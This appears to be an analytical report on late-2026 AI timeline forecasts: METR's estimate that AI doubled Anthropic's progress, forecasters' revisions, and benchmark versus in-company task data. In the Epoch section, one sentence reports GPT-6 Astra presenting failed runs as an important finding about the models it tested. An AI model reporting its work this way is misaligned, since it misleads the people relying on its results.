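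The two forecasters also still disagree, despite better methods. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was January 2027 and Lifland's was June 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070. Lifland's 10th percentile had barely moved since December, when it was mid-2027, but his median had come forward by more than two years. He had mostly moved probability from the 2030s and later to the years just before 2030.

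## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts that followed it

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Five days later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters said they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They based their revision on METR's estimate, which they could check only in part because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

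### METR's access and its estimate

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran for eleven weeks from 12 August and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and looked at data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

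The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between March 2024 and October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR put the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

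METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, and that he was willing to try more of them with AI. Another handed ten ideas at a time to agents. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

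Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra thinks labour may now need to speed up by about 10x. Ryan Greenblatt's April formula, which gives labour slightly more weight and leaves out the loss of easy improvements, requires about 5x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, which fits Cotra's figure, but developers have overestimated their own uplift before.

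### Evidence that outsiders can't inspect

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

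The redactions matter much more for some conclusions than for others. METR published the AECI trend, and its estimate of 1.9x is close to METR's overall judgement, so readers can see most of the case for a doubling. They can see much less of the case for the 80%. Anthropic also removed the evidence behind METR's confident statement that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Readers also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

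METR's assessment is worth taking seriously because METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data, and because it has contradicted Anthropic in public. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible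 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR doesn't seem to have found what it was hoping to find, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

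None of this suggests that METR misreported what it saw. A bigger limitation is that METR was unsure what the evidence meant. It says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. If the material were public, others could argue for a different interpretation. With the material redacted, even a forecaster who trusts METR completely has only an informed guess about AI's share.

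### The benchmark index behind the estimate

The 1.9x figure depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how difficult each benchmark is, give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. The figure drops to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would be a reason to distrust the 1.9x figure, and the second a reason to distrust the comparison with other companies.

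Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and that the rate was the same before and after it. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x and made that argument much harder to sustain. The difference matters for a forecast because a single 14-point jump on top of the old trend would produce the same 29-point gain in the first year as a faster trend, but in the second year the gain would be 15 points on the old trend and 29 on the faster one. Outsiders can't test the models whose scores help to distinguish the two cases.

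METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and their link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. It also considers that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. That seems unlikely to explain much, because the earlier period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with a separate acceleration. But that acceleration also makes a faster-rising index weaker evidence of automated research, because reasoning models were a new technique that sped up progress when AI was doing little of the research.

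METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the recent acceleration. He had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with them over the next two weeks. By Greenblatt's formula, if Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as on the old trend, research would go 1.37 times as fast with no help from AI. Overall progress would be about 1.25 times as fast, which is about a quarter of the way to a doubling.

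### From METR's estimate to a 2027 forecast

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings as a 1.7x acceleration due to AI, which is different from the earlier 1.7x estimate of the total acceleration. Their figure roughly equals the old pace of 1 plus AI's share, 80%, of the 0.9 increase that METR measured. The table repeats this calculation for other values that METR considered and for a smaller AI share.

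| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if AI's share is 50% | Due to AI, if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.05x | 1.08x |
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.45x | 1.7x |
| 2.9x (highest alternative analysis) | 1.95x | 2.5x |

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. He would therefore have had little reason to revise his forecast if either of the first two rows were true, but a strong reason if either of the last two were.

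To compare the 1.7x with the *AI 2027* scenario, the forecasters reproduced the scenario's approximate path in their model. That path reached 1.7x in about April 2027, so Anthropic appeared to be five months ahead of it. The forecasters' own August predictions had been slower than the scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

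They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | recent rate of AI progress |
| Extend labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 | staff reports |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | Anthropic's classification of its own work |
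| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | index scores, plus staff reports for the later date |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

The two dates for research taste (skill at choosing experiments) depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the method's inputs. Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier. But staff reports may be too optimistic, and correcting for that would make the labour-uplift date later.

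The automation method's forecast can depend heavily on the choice of curve. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped curve that starts from 1% reaches 99% in about June 2027. Anthropic's estimate relied on ratings by its own models, and the work it counted as led by Claude was still under human supervision.

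The forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report was their biggest reason, though they cited others. The results of the methods in the table mostly agree with these forecasts, but almost all the evidence comes from one company. An unusual feature of Anthropic's index, or a tendency among Anthropic's staff to overstate what AI does for them, would affect several rows.

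In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. He thinks forecasters shouldn't be so sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph.

### A result the model had given less than 4%

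Lifland and colleagues examined their model's inputs and structure to find out why it had been wrong. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. From one extrapolation, they infer that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised research uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did. This suggests a possible error, because a model that assumed a steadier relationship would have predicted less acceleration from the same scores.

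When a result had a prior probability of 4%, the measurement may be wrong, the model may be wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. Suppose METR would report an acceleration of this size 80% of the time if AI's true contribution were at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which would raise the probability of a contribution of at least 1.7x from 4% to only 25% for a forecaster who fully trusts the model.

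Few people should trust such a model fully. Suppose instead that the forecaster gives it a 75% chance of being sound, and puts the chance of a 1.7x contribution at 40% if it isn't. The prior probability of a 1.7x contribution is then 13%, and the report raises it to 54%. It also lowers the chance that the model is sound from 75% to 50%. So the forecaster should believe the acceleration more readily and rely less on the model to predict what comes next.

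The filtered version keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's 1.7x acceleration estimate and takes the date from those. This treats the estimate as certain and still assumes the model's structure is correct. Under 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations reach 1.7x by November, so the forecast comes from a small and unusual group. In the median case in that group, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

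The forecasters also tried a second filter, requiring a 1.2x acceleration in May, the level that Greenblatt's April estimate implied. This moved the predicted date later, because most of the futures that passed the first filter were accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months. February 2027 is therefore the weakest date in the table. It surprised the forecasters, so they sensibly used it alongside simpler methods that depend less on the model.

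In April, Greenblatt calculated that a 1.75x acceleration at Anthropic would move his median for the Automated Coder to the summer of 2027. The AI Futures Project's revision goes further than his because it concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone. But Greenblatt chose the size of his revision before METR had found anything, so it is harder to dismiss a large revision as an overreaction to a dramatic report.

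Some of the surprising information in METR's report was also already public. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the report. Anthropic had also said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI, which requires roughly a doubling. Forecasters who had already revised their forecasts in response to these statements had less reason to revise them again in November, because METR was partly confirming the company's figures using the company's data.

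### Google DeepMind's steady index

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

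This is a reason not to infer faster progress from the amount of code AI writes. It is also relevant to METR's 80% guess. If AI tools were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, a rival with strong models of its own should have seen some effect too, unless Anthropic had much better internal models or used them much better. Either is possible. Only one company has to reach the AI Futures Project's milestone, so a steady pace at Google DeepMind should lower a forecaster's confidence that AI tools were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration more than it should push back the forecast date.

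By the end of November, Google DeepMind's account had changed. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior figures, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, since AI could help build every new model without speeding up progress. The October report relied on an index tracked over time, so one interview shouldn't outweigh it, but the index couldn't have shown an acceleration that began after the report.

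### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A third company published a measurement that doesn't depend on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November, gives a history of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log P(each token, given the text before it)

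N is the number of tokens. A model's loss is 0.69 if it gives every correct token a probability of 50%, and 0.51 if it gives each one 60%. OpenAI used its own code as the text.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because in them each tenfold increase in computing power typically removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If the fraction is 20%, an avoidable loss of 1.00 falls to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

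Pretraining loss is harder to game than a benchmark score. The model only predicts text, so it has no checker to exploit and no task rules to break. The loss is averaged over every token, so memorising a few passages barely changes the result on a large sample. Private code is also less likely than public test questions to leak into training data. Loss has no perfect score beyond which it can't distinguish good models from better ones, although unpredictable text sets a floor.

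It isn't immune, however, because OpenAI controls both the code and the training data, and could train on very similar code without including the sample itself. Also, if the sample contains recent code that AI wrote, newer models might predict it well because it resembles their own output. A sample of older, human-written code would avoid that problem.

The loss also omits much that matters for a timeline, including the later stages of training, in which models learn to work as agents, and whether a model can choose a good experiment. There is no known conversion from loss to research ability, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that the Superhuman AI Researcher is approaching seven times as fast. The OpenAI data are useful to a forecaster who doubts Anthropic's index because they come from another company and don't share the index's faults. They make it more likely that progress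 sped up in 2026. They provide little evidence about whether AI was the cause, and OpenAI's post describes an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining as something that could conceivably begin in 2027.

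## Benchmark scores against work inside companies

OpenAI and Google have also published figures on how often AI agents complete the work that their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these figures to argue that METR's time horizons, and forecasts such as *AI 2027*, greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice, and that the gap is widening. A constant gap would push the forecast date for AGI later by a fixed amount, but a widening one could push it later by a decade or more.

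### How Naam compared them

METR has no reliable horizon for the newest models, but those models have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam converts into METR horizons. Such a conversion uses models that have both measurements to estimate how the horizon rises with the index, then applies that relationship to models that have only an index score. Naam then compares these converted horizons with each company's internal horizon, both at 80% success.

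| Horizon from benchmarks or forecasts | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Converted from the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the second row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal horizons, the benchmarks implied horizons of six to seven hours for the companies' own models.

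The first row is the fairest comparison. The ratios in the second row are about four times as large because they compare the best model available anywhere with the work of a different model. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation. At METR's usual ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

### What OpenAI measured

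In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether coding agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Naam relies on a second document with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these success rates from it:

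| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention, March | Completed without intervention, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve from tasks that take several hours to ones that take minutes, but it is close enough to 12 minutes to suggest that Naam read OpenAI's data correctly. His figure for Google comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's report that people were still involved in most code changes is consistent with a short horizon for unaided work, but it can't confirm a ratio of 41.

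An agent can be useful on tasks well beyond its unaided horizon. In the six months before OpenAI's September document, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so researchers got more than twice as many successes at that length as agents achieved alone. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

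OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 12-minute figure could still describe the same agents, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and doesn't require success four times out of five.

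Results also depend on the type of task. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. A single internal time horizon is an average over whatever mix of tasks the researchers gave the agents.

### Three objections

Naam considers three objections to his comparison: the ECI may be a poor measure for this purpose, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks in the internal data may be impossible.

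The index does mix different abilities. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. But these differences are too small to explain Naam's ratios. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so a two-point error would change a horizon by a factor of 1.3. The error would have to be about 25 points to produce a ratio of 33 by itself.

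A forecaster can also estimate the gap without the index. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol by June, and METR's lowest estimate of its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. The usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would put Sol's 80% horizon at two to three hours, which is still 9 to 14 times OpenAI's internal figure. The conversion may therefore have exaggerated the gap about threefold, but it doesn't explain all of it.

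A bigger problem is that the two datasets may measure task length differently. METR's task lengths come from people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on some issues. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a 12-minute task there would take one of METR's contractors between 1 and 3.6 hours. The ratio of 33 would then fall to between 2 and 7. Other corrections would widen the gap. For example, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28–47%.

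A ratio of horizons can also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's work, an agent with a 12-minute horizon would need little improvement to reach 30 minutes, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to 13.

The objection about Anthropic is harder to settle, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates. Naam calls it irresponsible that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its November assessment. He is right that outsiders need such data, but its absence doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are as limited as OpenAI's. Still, Anthropic would need a very large lead to explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months, and the two companies' public models are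 only a few points apart in Lee's figures. The objection weakens the ratios of 133 and 177 more, because if the best model on 1 September was Anthropic's, a fair comparison would use Anthropic's internal horizon.

METR's suite consists mostly of tasks that somebody has completed, while a researcher may ask an agent to do something impossible, such as rescue an idea that doesn't work or find a bug that is in someone else's system. If a fifth of assignments were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them.

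The table below shows horizons estimated from the success rates that EconoTimes reports, after excluding different assumed shares of impossible tasks. The estimates use the same kind of curve as METR's, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
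| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 3.9 months |

These numbers are all imprecise because there are only two bands. But even if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the October horizon would be less than three times as long. Impossible tasks can therefore explain only a small part of the gap in level, though they could explain most of the apparent slowness of growth.

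### A lower level or slower growth

Good evidence shows that AI models perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. METR's maintainers had also rejected about half of the code that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 33 or 41 is consistent with its account of what the graph measures.

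The evidence for slower growth is much weaker. Naam points out that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon should have grown by a factor of only 2.2 in those four months, and errors in METR's own estimates have often been about that large.

The March and October figures cover a longer period, and they are mixed. With no allowance for impossible tasks, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, which supports Naam, but the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6. Agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, whereas in March they had completed only 23% of tasks half as long. This shows, without fitting a curve, that the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months.

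On METR's suite, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the difference in OpenAI's data needs an explanation. One possible explanation is impossible tasks. Another is a change in what researchers delegate, since OpenAI says they increasingly give agents longer, higher-level tasks. If the four-hour tasks of October were less clearly defined than those of March, a constant success rate would hide an improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Agents may also really have become much better at hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones, as Naam believes.

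The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. The table shows how long an 80% horizon would take to reach 167 hours, a month of human work.

| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours (Naam's conversion for the best model) | 10 months | 13 months | 4 years |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's internal work) | 35 months | 4 years | 15 years |

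Accepting the lower level adds about two years at METR's latest rate. Accepting the slow growth as well turns a three-year wait into a 15-year one. A forecaster who agrees with Naam about the level but not the growth should therefore revise moderately, perhaps by less than two years, because a horizon requirement as long as Kokotajlo's one year for the Automated Coder may already allow for messier work. If so, subtracting the gap again would count it twice.

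Naam's argument also applies less directly to the AI Futures Project's November forecast than to the original scenario, because the November forecast is based mainly on METR's acceleration estimate for Anthropic. But a company can automate less of its work if its agents need frequent help, regardless of how its pace has changed so far.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR published a response to the gap on 20 November, the day before Naam's article. Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks related to AI research. They estimate that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

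That doubling time is a little shorter than the four months that many forecasters had been using, and it brings forward a milestone five doublings away by only two months. The estimate is mainly useful for checking whether the earlier trend continued beyond the point where the old suite ran out of hard tasks. The old suite could not have shown a bend in the curve just above 16 hours.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. METR described designs from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America, which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed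 evaluations useful. Both can be true if the bar was lower than what METR would need for its own work. METR's grades are more useful for a timeline because they compare models over time, and they show improvement from a low level.

However, two grades a year apart can't give a growth rate. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a small step or a large one, so nobody can use it to predict when a model will design evaluations as well as METR's best researchers. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasts of full research automation depend heavily on those tasks, so a more precise doubling time for verifiable tasks narrows the range of dates less than it appears to.

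One reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs checkable answers, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. If this is the main cause, progress on judgement could keep lagging even as the doubling time for verifiable tasks gets shorter.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In February, a senior researcher, Anson Ho, ran a similar test on his own job, and AI failed every task.

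*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best of the six models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was happy to automate the task. The newer models in Hong's November round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard for employees.

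The failures in October were mostly due to poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but it produced a chart with too much information. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

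Hong and colleagues point out that models scoring 65% may have met the easier requirements first, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Automation isn't necessarily far off, though, because success on whole tasks can rise suddenly, as with the multi-step tasks that Karpathy began to delegate. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time would complete the whole task about 1% of the time. A model that meets each one 90% of the time would complete it about 35% of the time, and at 97% the figure would be about 74%.

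Epoch's choice of tasks also makes its headline result less surprising. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, no model will ever appear to meet the standard on the rest. Forecasters therefore need to know how many tasks have been removed as well as how models score on those that remain.

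### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index shows what can happen when AI starts to cross such a threshold. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the agents' work at least as good as a human professional's. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields.

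In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The reader's comment, posted the day before, still cited 2.5% as evidence that AI was far from doing paid work.

Anthropic was reporting on its own model, and developers now have a reason to tune their models to this index. But the rise doesn't depend on one result. The same announcement gives scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than eight times the best score of a year earlier. These figures also partly support the objection that Anthropic is ahead in practical work. Astra led the ECI when Lee compared it with Fable 5.1, yet it completed only half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2, a newer model.

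A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% may reflect a smaller change in ability than it suggests. If each project had ten independent requirements, all of which had to be met, the agents would have gone from meeting about 69% of them to about 92%. The very low early score concealed how close the agents were to succeeding, and the steep rise since then could make progress look faster than it was.

The index therefore supports Naam's claim about the level of practical ability but contradicts a general version of his claim about its growth. Even the best model fell short of professional standard on most of the projects, although models had long scored near the maximum on many ordinary benchmarks. But performance on this kind of work improved very quickly, so a forecaster can't assume that benchmark scores will rise quickly while practical ability improves slowly.

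Freelance projects, however, differ from research inside a company. A client writes a brief for a stranger, who can deliver the finished product without knowing the organisation. The projects are therefore closer to METR's tasks than to an assignment from a colleague at OpenAI, which may depend on months of earlier experiments. AI could improve quickly at freelance projects and METR's tasks but more slowly at research inside a company.

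OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of past assignments. It already does something similar with the 41 research bugs it used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates on a larger set for several generations of models would show how fast agents are improving at real research, and they wouldn't depend on what researchers chose to delegate in a given month.

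## How forecasters' estimates moved and how their predictions have scored

Large groups also moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. One public series of forecasts began when Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised?*

| Date of estimate | Median date for AGI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
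| Early 2025 | about 2031 | 6 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 years |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 years |

The first row follows from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reports that the median rose by two years in the year to February 2026. The February estimate comes from a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The last estimate comes from Metaculus and dates from some time after 10 November.

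*When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, assemble a model car, average at least 90% on MMLU and score 90% on interview-level problems from the coding benchmark APPS. The last two conditions are scores on public tests, which leaked answers could inflate. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because it doesn't require long-term projects or new scientific ideas. Little of the AI news in 2026 concerned the model-car condition, so forecasters were probably reacting to AI progress in general when they brought the date forward by three years.

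The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a steady pace while the Metaculus median moved later and then back. Some forecasters may have lengthened their timelines in 2025 because, like Greenblatt, they had allowed for progress faster than the trend. Others may have been influenced by the general mood. The Metaculus series also isn't an independent check on the forecasts in earlier sections, because its page lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors.

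### A panel with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can't cost more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

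Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster 80% and 2047. These years assume that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, experts' forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century lowers those probabilities to roughly 40% and 60%, which puts the experts' unconditional median around 2057.

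The panel might also take time to agree that AGI had arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a related problem with another of the panel's questions. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" AI progress, but the published report treated their answers as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist could be sure that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" without giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

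The panel's views changed only a little. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Wiblin's review in July 2026

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made an episode in January 2026 about why timelines had lengthened, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. In July he reviewed what had happened since and shortened his own timeline by about a year, a change he thought was typical of people who follow AI closely.

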